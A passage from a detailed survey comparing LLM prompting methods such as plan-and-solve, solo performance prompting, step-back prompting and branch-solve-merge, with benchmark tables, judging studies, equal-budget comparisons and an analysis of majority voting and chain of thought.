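A weakness of BSM in judging is that it sums the scores, giving every criterion the same weight. Suppose a program that doesn't work scores 1 for correctness and 5 for each of four other criteria, a total of 21. A working program with 5 for correctness, three 4s and a 3 gets 20 and loses. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) addresses this by asking a model which criterion in each pair is more important and deriving weights from the answers. The model compares each pair in both orders, and if the results disagree, neither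 criterion counts as more important. BSM takes the same precaution when comparing answers.

The scores may also be less independent than the criteria. Raters of essays often show a halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait raises the scores for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this effect in LLM judges too, but no judge showed more of it than the more halo-prone of the two human raters on two sets of essays where people and models used the same scales. Separate calls don't necessarily prevent the effect, because every solve prompt in BSM contains both answers in full, so five scores could partly reflect one general impression.

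### One call per criterion, or one for all

Later studies have directly tested whether a judge should consider each criterion in a separate call. These studies fixed the criteria in advance, so they tested BSM's solve step without its branch step.

One reason to score each criterion in a separate call is that criteria in a shared prompt can affect each other. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which a prompt lists several criteria shifts the scores. Separate calls avoid this, but they don't make a judge reliable. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on answers about images, one criterion at a time, and even the strongest judges got every criterion right for only about a third of the open-ended tasks.

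Mikhailov and colleagues compared judging each criterion in a separate call with judging all the criteria in a single call, and found no benefit from separate calls. They measured how well judges matched human verdicts on five criteria, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to each possible verdict. When the judges gave only verdicts, separate calls lowered the average score by 0.2 points. When they wrote a rationale before each verdict, separate calls lowered it by 3.0 points, and all twelve judges did worse, even though their rationales were about twice as long.

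Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, made the same comparison with the newer models GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They tested each model on nine sets of human-graded material, for 27 comparisons in total. Judging all the criteria together and judging them in separate calls gave results within five points of each other in 16 comparisons. Seven were inconclusive, and only four showed a significant difference. Luna and Gemini were about six points more accurate on essays by language learners when they judged the criteria together. Separate calls were better for Luna on long answers to questions, by 5.3 points, and for Gemini on assistant replies, by 4.5.

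Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. The judge writes a verdict and an explanation for every criterion either way, and output makes up most of the cost.

These results make it unlikely that separate calls help current judges in general, though they don't contradict the gains Saha and colleagues measured with LLaMA-2. The effect of a judging prompt varies with the model. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compared nine prompting strategies on four open-weight judges in 27 languages. The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of strategy for 1.2%. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised one judge's average score by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered another's by 0.32. Most of the texts were human-written reference answers,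 so these figures measure shifts in scores rather than the accuracy of each strategy.

### Who writes the criteria

Other studies have tested the branch step, in which the model writes its own criteria. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write yes-or-no checklists in six ways and gave them to eight judges. When choosing between two answers, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. No single way of writing the checklists was best for every judge.

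They also tried using a checklist only when a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed. This significantly improved accuracy in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method, but made no significant difference in any combination when judges scored single answers.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, compared criteria written by models with criteria written by experts, neither of whom saw the answers first. Their benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, and the table gives the percentage for which each judge chose the same answer as people did:

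| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Experts' criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Every judge scored higher when it wrote its own criteria, but the two strongest in the table gained only about 3 points. With the experts' criteria, the same judges gained another 22 to 28 points. The benchmark probably exaggerates this gap because Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including ones where the worse answer was longer or better formatted and ones where model judges had reasoned badly. This selection also explains why some scores are below the 50% expected from guessing.

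One of their examples shows how poor criteria can reverse a verdict. A user asks for Java code that converts database queries from SQL to MongoDB in "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The experts' criteria require the answer to acknowledge this and state which cases it covers. The model's criteria instead require particular software libraries and complete coverage. The judge therefore rejects the answer that acknowledges its limits and accepts one that falsely claims to handle everything. Scoring each of the model's criteria in a separate call would not have helped.

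Good criteria don't guarantee a good verdict either. In another case, the experts' criteria required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that one answer lacked it, but chose that answer anyway for its better explanation.

Generating more criteria made little difference. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled sets of criteria and 46.8% with 32. In the RubricBench tests, the quality of the criteria mattered more than the number. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with two of the experts' criteria for each question, compared with 58.0% using its own. Since branch-solve-merge, researchers have also trained judges to plan their evaluations instead of relying on a prompt.

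## The four methods side by side

All four methods put extra text in front of the answer. They differ in who decides what that text covers, and in how much of it is in the prompt when the model writes the answer. In this table, k is the number of sub-tasks in branch-solve-merge (BSM):

| | Plan-and-solve | SPP | Step-back | BSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text before the answer | A plan, then the working | Personas, advice, drafts and criticism | Principles, or passages found with a broader question | Sub-tasks and a solution to each |
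| Who chooses the parts | The model | The model chooses the personas, but the prompt fixes the phases | The prompt fixes the two stages, and the model fills them in | The model, up to a limit in the prompt |
| Order of work | Sequential | Sequential | Sequential | Parallel between branch and merge |
| Calls | 2 | 1 | 2 | k + 2, or k + 1 if a program does the merging |
| Worked examples | None | Two, the same for every task | One in science, up to five for factual questions | None |
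| What each call contains | The second call contains everything so far | The only call contains everything so far | The second call contains the question and the principles or passages | A solve call contains one sub-task, and the merge contains the solutions |

The number of calls is a poor guide to how much computation a method uses. The second call in plan-and-solve only extracts the answer so that a program can score it, and a person reading the first reply could skip that call. SPP uses a single call, but its prompt contains two long worked discussions and the model then writes a third. The methods differ in how much text they involve, and this could account for part of any gain.

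### One problem, four ways

An invented problem illustrates the differences. A school takes 130 pupils on a trip, with one adult for every 10 pupils, in three buses with 48 passenger seats each. How many seats stay empty? There are 13 adults, so 143 people travel. The buses have 3 × 48 = 144 seats, which leaves one empty. Someone who forgets the adults will answer 14.

This is roughly what a model would write if each method worked as intended:

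| Method | Call | The prompt contains | The model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-solve | 1 | The problem and the planning instruction | A plan to count the adults, add the pupils, count the seats and subtract, followed by 13, 143, 144 and 1 |
| | 2 | All of that, and a phrase asking for the number | 1 |
| SPP | 1 | The instruction, two worked examples and the problem | A list of participants, including a Trip Organiser; opening advice; a draft answer of 144 − 130 = 14; an objection that adults need seats too; and a corrected answer of 144 − 143 = 1 |
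| Step-back | 1 | A worked example, the problem and a request for principles | Empty seats equal total seats minus passengers, and a ratio gives the number of adults |
| | 2 | A worked example, the problem and those principles | 13 adults, 143 passengers, 144 seats, 1 empty |
| BSM | 1 | The problem and a request for separate sub-tasks | Two sub-tasks: count the people and count the seats |
| | 2 | The sub-task about people | 143 |
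| | 3 | The sub-task about seats | 144 |
| | 4 | Both results and a request to combine them | 144 − 143 = 1 |

Plan-and-solve uses two calls in total, SPP one, step-back prompting two and BSM four. In BSM, calls 2 and 3 can run at the same time.

The BSM split works because neither count depends on the other. If the number of adults were a separate sub-task, the call that counts the people would lack a number it needs. Least-to-most prompting handles that kind of dependence. Saha and colleagues did not test BSM on arithmetic. For step-back prompting, the table follows the physics prompts. On GSM8K, Zheng and colleagues combined the principles and the solution, which would take one call here.

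### Calls for one verdict

When BSM judges two answers, the number of calls follows from its published algorithm. One run makes a branch call, a solve call for each of the k criteria, and a merge. The program then repeats the whole run with the answers swapped:

- If the model does the merging, the total is 2 × (1 + k + 1) = 2k + 4 calls.
- If the program adds up the scores, the total is 2 × (1 + k) = 2k + 2 calls.

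With five criteria, that is 14 or 12 calls. The second branch call is redundant. It should return the same criteria as the first, because the branch prompt contains the question but neither answer and the model uses greedy decoding. A program that saved the criteria would need 2k + 1 calls, or 11.

Self-consistency with five samples in each order takes 10 calls, nearly as many as BSM. Saha and colleagues also combined the two methods by sampling five evaluations for each criterion and averaging the scores. With five criteria, this takes 2 × (1 + 25) = 52 calls, 40 more than BSM alone. It lowered position bias on the writing questions only from 17.3% to 15.3% and left agreement with people at 0.55.

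### Where an error can enter

A plan-and-solve reply to the bus problem goes wrong if the plan leaves out the adults. The model can still depart from a bad plan while carrying it out, as it did with the backwards subtraction in the cafeteria example. But the method has no step for checking the plan. The second call only extracts the number, so if the working ends in 14, the extracted answer will almost certainly be 14.

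SPP does include checking. If the Trip Organiser wrongly states that the adults will travel by car, another character could object, but the same model writes that character's lines and may repeat the mistake. In the prompt's own first example, the Math Expert checks a correct solution to the Game of 24, writes "12 + 12 = 12" and approves the answer. The error does no harm there, but the example is an odd one for teaching a model to criticise carefully. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a well-chosen persona can still give a wrong answer.

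In step-back prompting, a wrong or incomplete principle is carried into the second prompt. The physics version instructs the model to follow the principles, which gives it little reason to question them. In the problem about two charged spheres, for example, the first step omitted the rule about whole units of charge, and the second step didn't add it. The prompt for factual questions reduces this problem by allowing the model to ignore irrelevant passages.

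The model can also fail to use a correct principle. In one physics problem from Zheng and colleagues, a student measures the circumference of a helium balloon at three temperatures and plots the cube of the circumference against temperature. The cube is proportional to the balloon's volume, so the extrapolated line should reach zero at some temperature. In the first stage, the model produced the ideal gas law and a definition of absolute zero, which are enough to find this answer. In the second stage, it applied two other gas laws and chose "a cubic relationship" instead.

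Whether a later call in BSM can repair an earlier mistake depends on what its prompt contains. When BSM writes a story, the merge prompt includes both groups of words, both half-stories and an instruction not to miss any word, so the merge can restore a word that a half-story leaves out. But if the branch step leaves a word out of both groups, no later prompt contains it. When BSM judges answers, adding up scores can't make up for a missing criterion. In the version where a model writes the verdict, the merge prompt contains the question, the criteria, and the scores with their explanations, but not the answers, so the model couldn't assess the answers on a new criterion either.

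### How reliabilities multiply

If a task needs every part to be right, the chance of success is a product. For a story in two halves, it is

P(complete story) = P(both halves complete) × P(merge keeps every word)

Saha and colleagues' error counts give an estimate of both factors. Of 100 stories by LLaMA-2-70B-chat, 60 lacked a word that one of the half-stories had left out. If the merge never restored a missing word, the other 40 reached it with all ten words, and 28 of them kept all ten. The factors are therefore 40/100 and 28/40:

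0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28

If the two halves of a story are equally reliable and independent, each is complete about 63% of the time, since 0.63² ≈ 0.40. BSM would only match direct prompting's 22% if each half were complete about 56% of the time, so its margin was modest. A perfect merge would raise BSM's score to 40%, and perfect half-stories would raise it to 70%.

Splitting the words into four groups should make each short story easier to write, but it adds merges. One extra round of splitting would require ten calls in BSM: three to branch, four to solve and three to merge. If each merge kept every word 70% of the time, all three would do so only 34% of the time (0.70³), even if every short story included all its words. The extra split would therefore help only if merging shorter stories were more reliable than that, which it probably would be.

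The same formula doesn't apply to judging, where a wrong score on one criterion may leave the winner unchanged. In the example where answer B wins 19 to 17, a one-point error still leaves B ahead. An error in one of many separate calls therefore matters less in judging than in a story where every word counts.

### Why the original papers cannot rank the methods

The four papers differ in almost everything that affects a score:

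| | Plan-and-solve | SPP | Step-back | BSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama2-13b-chat | PaLM-2L, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B | LLaMA-2-7B-chat and 70B-chat, Vicuna-33B, GPT-4 |
| Benchmarks | **GSM8K**, **StrategyQA**, five other arithmetic sets, CommonsenseQA, Last Letters, Coin Flip | Trivia Creative Writing, Codenames Collaborative, Logic Grid Puzzle | **GSM8K**, **StrategyQA**, MMLU physics and chemistry, TimeQA, SituatedQA, MuSiQue | MT-Bench, stories with ten required words |
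| Main baselines | Zero-shot and few-shot chain of thought, program of thought | Direct prompting, chain of thought, Self-Refine | Direct prompting, chain of thought, "Take a deep breath", ordinary retrieval | Direct prompting, plan-and-solve, self-consistency |
| Scoring | Accuracy of the extracted answer | Matching words or answers with the expected ones | PaLM-2L compares the answer with the expected one | Agreement with people, measures of bias, a count of missing words, GPT-4's preference between stories |

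Only GSM8K and StrategyQA, in bold, appear in more than one column. Step-back prompting scored 84.3% on GSM8K and 86.4% on StrategyQA, while PS+, the longer plan-and-solve prompt, scored 59.3% and 65.4%. But step-back prompting was tested on PaLM-2L, which scored 75.8% and 82.8% with direct prompting, well above what text-davinci-003 reached with PS+. The StrategyQA results also come from 229 questions in one paper and 2,290 in the other, and step-back prompting used retrieved documents on that benchmark.

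Gains over zero-shot chain of thought don't give a fair comparison either. On GSM8K, PS+ gained 2.9 points with text-davinci-003 and step-back prompting lost 0.1 with PaLM-2L, which reverses the order of the raw scores. But with zero-shot chain of thought, text-davinci-003 got 43.6% of the questions wrong and PaLM-2L only 15.6%. A prompt that fixes skipped steps has less room to improve a model that skips fewer of them.

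Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, make the general argument that gains measured with different models, wordings, decoding settings and answer-extraction rules can't be credited to the prompting technique alone. Their data show how large the effect of the models can be. With the same direct prompt, accuracy averaged 60.8% over all 244 combinations of model and dataset they tested, but 12.5 points lower (48.3%) over the 80 that used models with no built-in reasoning requested.

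On those 80 combinations, with the questions and answer extraction held fixed, plan-and-solve scored 4.6 points higher than direct prompting, and an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt scored 4.4 points higher than direct prompting. The difference between plan-and-solve and chain-of-thought was not significant. The study covers only multiple-choice questions and doesn't include SPP, step-back prompting or BSM.

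### Comparisons on the same models

Among the four original papers, the only direct comparison is between BSM and plan-and-solve, which Saha and colleagues adapted to their own tasks. For judging, their adaptation is close to BSM but applies all the criteria in one call. For stories, its "plan" is only a topic, whereas BSM also divides the ten words into groups, so BSM's lead could come from the division, the separate calls or both. A closer control would have the model write the topic, the groups and then the whole story in one call.

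SPP and step-back prompting met in a later study. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Reasoning for Large Language Models*, ran both on seven tasks while testing a prompt that makes the model choose its own reasoning method. The table gives scores in percent:

| Task | GPT-4, SPP | GPT-4, step-back | GPT-3.5, SPP | GPT-3.5, step-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia Creative Writing | 86.1 | 78.7 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
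| Game of 24 | 17.0 | 9.0 | 16.0 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | 92.9 | 93.3 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| HotpotQA (linking several facts) | 76.3 | 81.0 | 21.7 | 19.0 |
| BigToM (what characters believe) | 55.0 | 42.0 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| Code readability | 67.2 | 80.9 | 68.4 | 64.2 |
| MMLU science and maths | 87.4 | 84.1 | 68.9 | 78.8 |

The better method depended on the model on five of the seven tasks. Some differences are tiny, such as 0.4 points on GSM8K, and the 3.3-point difference on MMLU with GPT-4 is only five questions out of 151. The changes on code and MMLU are larger, though, so a ranking from one model may not hold for another.

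SPP led on the Game of 24 with both models, but its prompt includes a solved Game of 24 puzzle. The published prompt also requires a profile of each participant, so it is the variant that scored slightly below plain SPP in the original paper. The GPT-4 trivia result is more useful. SPP beat chain of thought there by 9.9 points, which supports the original finding, though three of the study's seven authors had also worked on SPP.

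*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tests plan-and-solve and step-back prompting on the same four models, using 40 solvable planning tasks. Plan-and-solve raised GPT-4o's success rate from 57.5% to 75.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 45.0% to 65.0%. Chain of thought did about as well, at 77.5% and 62.5%. No prompting strategy improved on direct prompting with the smaller Gemini model, Flash-Lite. Before correction for multiple comparisons, only three gains were significant, two from chain of thought and one from plan-and-solve. With 40 tasks, the study could detect only large effects, so it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit from step-back prompting.

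### Which tasks suit each design

Plan-and-solve suits multi-step problems where a model might skip a step. The original evidence is strongest for arithmetic with text-davinci-003. The later planning results suggest that the method is useful more widely, but not that it outperforms ordinary chain of thought. Plan-and-solve is the easiest of the four methods to try because it adds only an instruction.

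SPP has its best support on texts that must include many separate facts, with a model that can sustain a long scripted discussion.

Step-back prompting suits questions about a narrow detail that a broader document would answer, if the system can search for that document. Without search, its clearest gains are with PaLM-2L on physics and chemistry questions.

BSM suits judgments on several criteria that a model can assess separately, especially when the judge's verdict often changes with the order of the answers. Its results on stories also support splitting a list of requirements across separate calls, but only if the merge keeps what those calls produce.

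## Tests by other researchers, 2024

In 2024, other researchers published scores for plan-and-solve and solo performance prompting (SPP). Some were comparing them with a new method. Others wanted to know whether elaborate prompts beat simple ones with the same amount of compute, and which questions written reasoning helps with. Only Gao and colleagues tested step-back prompting, and none of the researchers tested branch-solve-merge (BSM).

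### SPP against meta-prompting

Suzgun and Kalai (2024), in *Meta-Prompting*, ran SPP on eight tasks with GPT-4. Their own method, meta-prompting, also has the model invent experts, but each expert gets a separate call:

1. A call to the model as "conductor" contains the problem. The model writes instructions for an expert, such as "Expert Mathematician".
2. A program sends those instructions, and nothing else, to the same model in a new call.
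3. The program adds the reply to the conductor's history. The conductor then consults another expert or gives a final answer.

In SPP, every character's lines follow all the earlier lines, mistakes included. Suzgun and Kalai argue that models tend to stick to their mistakes, and that a call without the earlier attempts in its prompt has "fresh eyes". The table gives scores in percent:

| Task | Direct prompting | Zero-shot chain of thought | SPP | Meta-prompting, no code |
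|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate-in-One (find the winning chess move) | 36.4 | 32.8 | 17.2 | 57.2 |
| Game of 24 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 25.0 | 11.0 |
| Geometric Shapes (name a shape from drawing commands) | 56.8 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 58.4 |
| MGSM (GSM8K problems in other languages) | 84.4 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 |
| Multi-Step Arithmetic | 84.0 | 83.2 | 91.6 | 84.8 |
| Python Programming Puzzles | 31.1 | 36.3 | 32.5 | 32.7 |
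| Sonnet Writing | 62.0 | 71.2 | 73.2 | 77.6 |
| Word Sorting | 80.4 | 83.6 | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| Average | 54.8 | 59.1 | 57.7 | 61.4 |

SPP beat direct prompting by 3 points on average and trailed "Let's think step by step" by 1.4. (The paper's abstract implies a lead of only 1.9 points over direct prompting, but it gives meta-prompting's lead over direct prompting as 17.1 points, where the table has 18.1.)

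That average depends mostly on two large, opposite results. SPP solved 22 more of the 100 Game of 24 puzzles than direct prompting, and 48 fewer of the 250 chess problems. Without the Game of 24, its average lead would be 0.3 points. SPP's published prompt contains a solved Game of 24 puzzle, so its result on this task probably overstates how well it works.

The chess result fits the fresh-eyes argument. If one character proposes a wrong move, the model writes every later line with that move in its context. But meta-prompting also makes several calls per problem, so its 57.2% could come from the extra attempts.

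Sonnet Writing is closest to the tasks SPP was meant for. The poem must follow a fixed rhyme scheme and contain three given words. SPP scored 11 points higher than direct prompting, but a prompt describing a single generic expert, with no discussion, scored 74.0%, slightly more than SPP. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that personas help with form more than with facts, and it does not suggest that the discussion added anything.

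In the paper's main comparison, meta-prompting scored 15.2 points higher than SPP. Its conductor could have Python code written and run, which SPP could not do, and this accounts for 11.5 of the points. Without code, meta-prompting led by 3.7 points, all of it due to chess. On the other seven tasks, SPP averaged 63.5% and meta-prompting 62.0%.

### Plan-and-solve against Self-Discover

Zhou, Pujara and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-DISCOVER*, used plan-and-solve as a baseline. (Their lead author is Pei Zhou. Denny Zhou, who led the work on least-to-most prompting, is a co-author, as are all the other authors of step-back prompting.)

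In Self-Discover, the model assembles its own reasoning plan for each type of task. It starts from 39 short descriptions of ways to approach a problem, such as simplifying it or listing its assumptions. In the first call, the model receives these descriptions and a few examples of the task without answers, and selects the descriptions that seem useful. In the second, it rewords them to fit the task, so that "break the problem into subproblems" might become an instruction to calculate each arithmetic operation in order. In the third, it turns them into a form with named blanks, guided by a human-written form for a different task. The model makes these three calls once per task, then answers each question by filling in the form.

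One task, for example, is to name the shape drawn by a list of line commands. The model's form had blanks for the start and end of each line and for whether the path was closed. The model filled them in, found that the path had seven corners and returned to its starting point, and correctly answered "heptagon". With chain of thought and with plan-and-solve, it wrongly stated that the path didn't close and answered "kite".

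The tests covered 23 difficult tasks known as BIG-Bench Hard, 200 competition problems from a dataset called MATH, and Thinking for Doing (T4D), where the model must choose an action by working out what characters know. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard, PaLM 2-L | BIG-Bench Hard, GPT-4 | T4D, PaLM 2-L | T4D, GPT-4 | MATH, PaLM 2-L | MATH, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
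| Direct prompting | 56 | 58 | 30 | 51 | 45 | 70.5 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 60 | 75 | 40 | 52 | 42 | 71 |
| Plan-and-solve | 61 | 73 | 42 | 53 | 49 | 70 |
| Self-Discover | 67 | 81 | 69 | 85 | 50.5 | 73 |

Plan-and-solve scored within two points of chain of thought in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, MATH with PaLM 2-L, it scored 7 points higher, a difference of 14 problems out of 200 that could still be due to chance. The sample Zhou and colleagues published uses the short plan-and-solve prompt, "Let's devise a plan and solve the problem", without the extra instructions of PS+.

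On T4D, plan-and-solve's general request for a plan added one or two points to chain of thought, while Self-Discover, in which the model writes a form designed for the task, added about 30. So planning can help a great deal on T4D, but the model needs a good plan, and the general request didn't produce one. The comparison is uneven because Self-Discover gave the model several examples of the task before it wrote the form, while plan-and-solve gave it only the question at hand.

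Zhou and colleagues judged 87.5% of PaLM 2-L's plans on MATH to be correct, meaning that a person could solve the problem by following the plan. About three-quarters of the failures were calculation errors, which a better planning prompt can't do much about.

Both papers were promoting a rival to the method they used as a baseline, so the researchers had little reason to look for the best wording of the baseline prompt. This casts doubt on the size of their own methods' leads. It matters less for the comparisons of SPP with direct prompting and of plan-and-solve with chain of thought, because all four were baselines.

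### Giving every method the same budget

Zhou and colleagues also report that Self-Discover beat self-consistency with a tenth of the computation. They compared the two methods on only two tasks and measured computation by counting model calls, though they acknowledge that Self-Discover's prompts and replies are longer.

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, examined how much of the reported gains came from this kind of hidden spending. (Junlin Wang, the lead author, is a different person from the Wangs who led the work on self-consistency, plan-and-solve and SPP.) They measured cost in three ways, where n_I is the number of tokens in the prompts and n_O the number the model writes:

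- Calls: the number of requests, with each sampled answer counted separately.
- Tokens: n_I + n_O.
- Money: α₁n_I + α₂n_O, where α₁ and α₂ are the provider's prices per token.

Wang and colleagues prefer counting tokens to counting calls, because calls vary so much in length. Suppose a question takes 200 tokens and each answer takes 150. Self-consistency with 20 samples uses 20 calls and, if the program submits the question once, 3,200 tokens. If six copies of the model debate for three rounds, and each copy's prompt includes every answer from earlier rounds, the debate uses 18 calls but more than 20,000 tokens. To demonstrate the problem with counting calls, Wang and colleagues built a method that packs several solutions into each call. It appeared to beat self-consistency when they counted calls, but never when they counted tokens.

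In the main experiments, each method could use up to about 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, and self-consistency had the same budget. The experiments tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open-weight models on 100 questions from each of five datasets: GSM8K, MATH, TheoremQA (university mathematics), CommonsenseQA and HotpotQA (questions that link several facts).

Self-consistency with an ordinary chain of thought matched or beat the other methods on most datasets, including debate, plan-and-solve, least-to-most prompting and Reflexion, in which the model criticises its answer and tries again. The main exception was HotpotQA with GPT-3.5, where self-consistency did better with plan-and-solve than with chain of thought. The lead was five points on 100 questions, or five answers, and no other dataset showed a similar advantage in the main results, though a plan that lists the facts to find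 could plausibly help with questions like HotpotQA's. With some other models, a prompt other than chain of thought did best on some datasets.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains of plan-and-solve and least-to-most prompting come mainly from a larger budget. This is too strong for plan-and-solve, which used more tokens than its original baseline only to write the plan. The equal-budget test suggests that, on most tasks, using tokens for a plan improves results no more than using them for another sample.

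The explanation fits debate better. With six copies of the model, the first round is identical to self-consistency with six samples, so the two methods are equally accurate up to that point. In the second round, accuracy rose more slowly than with further independent samples. The answers also became less varied from round to round, as copies that had the others' answers in their prompts converged, sometimes on a wrong answer. SPP's characters share a text in the same way, but Wang and colleagues did not test SPP.

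### A search that beat the vote

One elaborate method, Tree of Thoughts, did improve accuracy enough to justify its extra computation. The model proposes several possible next steps, rates them, drops the weak ones and continues from the rest. With GPT-4, the method's top answer was right for 74% of 100 hard Game of 24 puzzles when it kept five partial solutions at a time, compared with 17% for a vote among 100 chains of thought.

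When a program chose which steps to keep at random instead of by rating, the top answer was never right. With GPT-4 both proposing and rating steps, the 100 puzzles cost about $160. Using GPT-3.5 for the ratings cut the cost to about $34, and the share of puzzles with at least one correct solution fell only from 76% to 72%.

Wang and colleagues write that Tree of Thoughts did worse than self-consistency with GPT-3.5 for both jobs, but this depends on the measure. At least one of 100 chains of thought was right for 46% of the puzzles, compared with 35% for Tree of Thoughts. But the top answer was right for only 4% of the puzzles with chains of thought, compared with 25% with Tree of Thoughts. The more generous measure is reasonable for this game because a calculator can check every attempt. When answers can't be checked this way, the user needs the method to pick the right one.

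### When a majority vote finds the right answer

Wang and colleagues also analysed why voting works. Suppose each sampled answer to a question is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all wrong answers agree. With an odd number of samples n, the vote is right with probability

P(vote correct) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n samples are right. The formula gives these percentages:

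| Samples | p = 40% | p = 50% | p = 60% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| 5 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 68.3 | 94.2 |
| 21 | 17.4 | 50.0 | 82.6 | 99.9 |
| 41 | 9.7 | 50.0 | 90.3 | 100.0 |

Taking more samples makes the vote more likely to select the model's most common answer. This raises accuracy when each sample has more than a 50% chance of being right, and lowers it when the chance is lower. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell with more samples on questions where the right answer was not the most common one.

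The threshold of 50% applies only when there are two possible answers. With more, the right answer has to be more likely than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 35% of the time and three wrong ones 25%, 20% and 20% of the time, a large vote will pick the right one. If a single wrong answer comes up 45% of the time, the vote will pick that one instead.

Scores rise smoothly and then level off as samples are added because a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. For example, 100 questions with two possible answers each might include 70 where p, the chance that a single sample is correct, is 60% and 30 where it is 40%. A single sample per question would get 54 right on average, and a majority vote among 21 would get about 63. With more samples, the average would approach 70 but not exceed it, because the vote becomes almost certain to be wrong on the other 30. A method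 that raises p on those questions, as a good search result might, can exceed that limit.

Voting is also a poor fit for the Game of 24 because only 7.6% of GPT-4's chains were right, and correct solutions can take different forms, which may split the vote.

### BSM's comparison at equal samples

BSM did better in a similar comparison, although its own designers ran it. Saha and colleagues had given self-consistency as many samples as BSM had sub-tasks, and BSM still agreed with people slightly more often and showed clearly less position bias. They argue that the different sub-tasks must explain the improvement, because the two methods use similar amounts of computation. The budgets weren't quite equal, since BSM also makes calls to choose the criteria and the researchers didn't match the number of tokens.

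The result doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who tested questions with one short answer. A judge's position bias affects every sample, so voting preserves it, just as voting preserves a wrong answer when p is below 50%. Scoring each criterion separately changes the question in each call, which can weaken the bias.

The comparison on stories, where the model chose among its own attempts instead of voting, is less convincing. If the model wrote two stories, to match BSM's two sub-tasks, and each had an independent 22% chance of being complete, at least one would be complete 39% of the time. Choosing among attempts scored 24%. The attempts were probably not independent, since some sets of words are harder than others, but the model may also have picked incomplete stories over complete ones. A simple program that counted the required words in each story would have been a stronger baseline,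 and BSM's 28% might not have beaten it.

### Where a chain of thought helps

All these comparisons are based on the assumption that the model should write out some reasoning. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, tested that assumption, first by collecting published results. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct prompting on the same model and data, with 1,218 comparisons in total. They left out methods that need several model calls.

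Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking a coin through a series of flips, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. The average across these three categories rose from 45.5 to 56.9, while the average across all the others rose from 56.1 to 56.8. Sprague and colleagues do not count the smaller gain as a success, because a chain of thought takes more computation than a direct answer, and the same computation might have produced a larger gain if used another way.

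They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets. These are the average accuracies in percent without worked examples:

| Type of question | Direct prompting | Chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning (such as murder mysteries and reading comprehension) | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

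Part of the gain on knowledge questions also came from mathematics. On MMLU, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply. Step-back prompting's gains in physics and chemistry were on MMLU questions too, many of which need a calculation.

Some tasks outside mathematics and logic are exceptions. On StrategyQA, whose questions need several unstated steps, chain of thought significantly improved the results of 10 of the 14 models. On CommonsenseQA, it did worse than direct prompting with 9 of the 14.

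In the original plan-and-solve paper, PS+ beat zero-shot chain of thought on CommonsenseQA by 6.7 points, but the comparison did not include direct prompting. If chain of thought lowered text-davinci-003's accuracy on this test, as it did for most of these later models, some of that gain may only have made up for the loss.

Sprague and colleagues also tested a set of open-ended requests, BiGGen Bench, with a prompt that asked for a plan before the response. An LLM judge scored only the response, not the plan. On average, the share of good responses rose from 71.5% to 72.3%. It rose by 12 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell by 24 with a small Qwen model. Planning first therefore did not reliably improve open-ended writing either, although this prompt did not include SPP's discussion or BSM's separate calls.

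### Planning and carrying out the plan

Plan-and-solve rests on the idea that models skip steps because they lack a plan. To test how much a plan contributes, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. In one of their GSM8K problems, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. If Kelly is right, a suitable plan is the line of code "people = 48 / 1.2". The model wrote a plan of this kind, and they then got the answer in one of three ways:

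- The model gave the answer immediately after the plan.
- The model worked through the plan step by step.
- A program ran the plan, which here gives 40.

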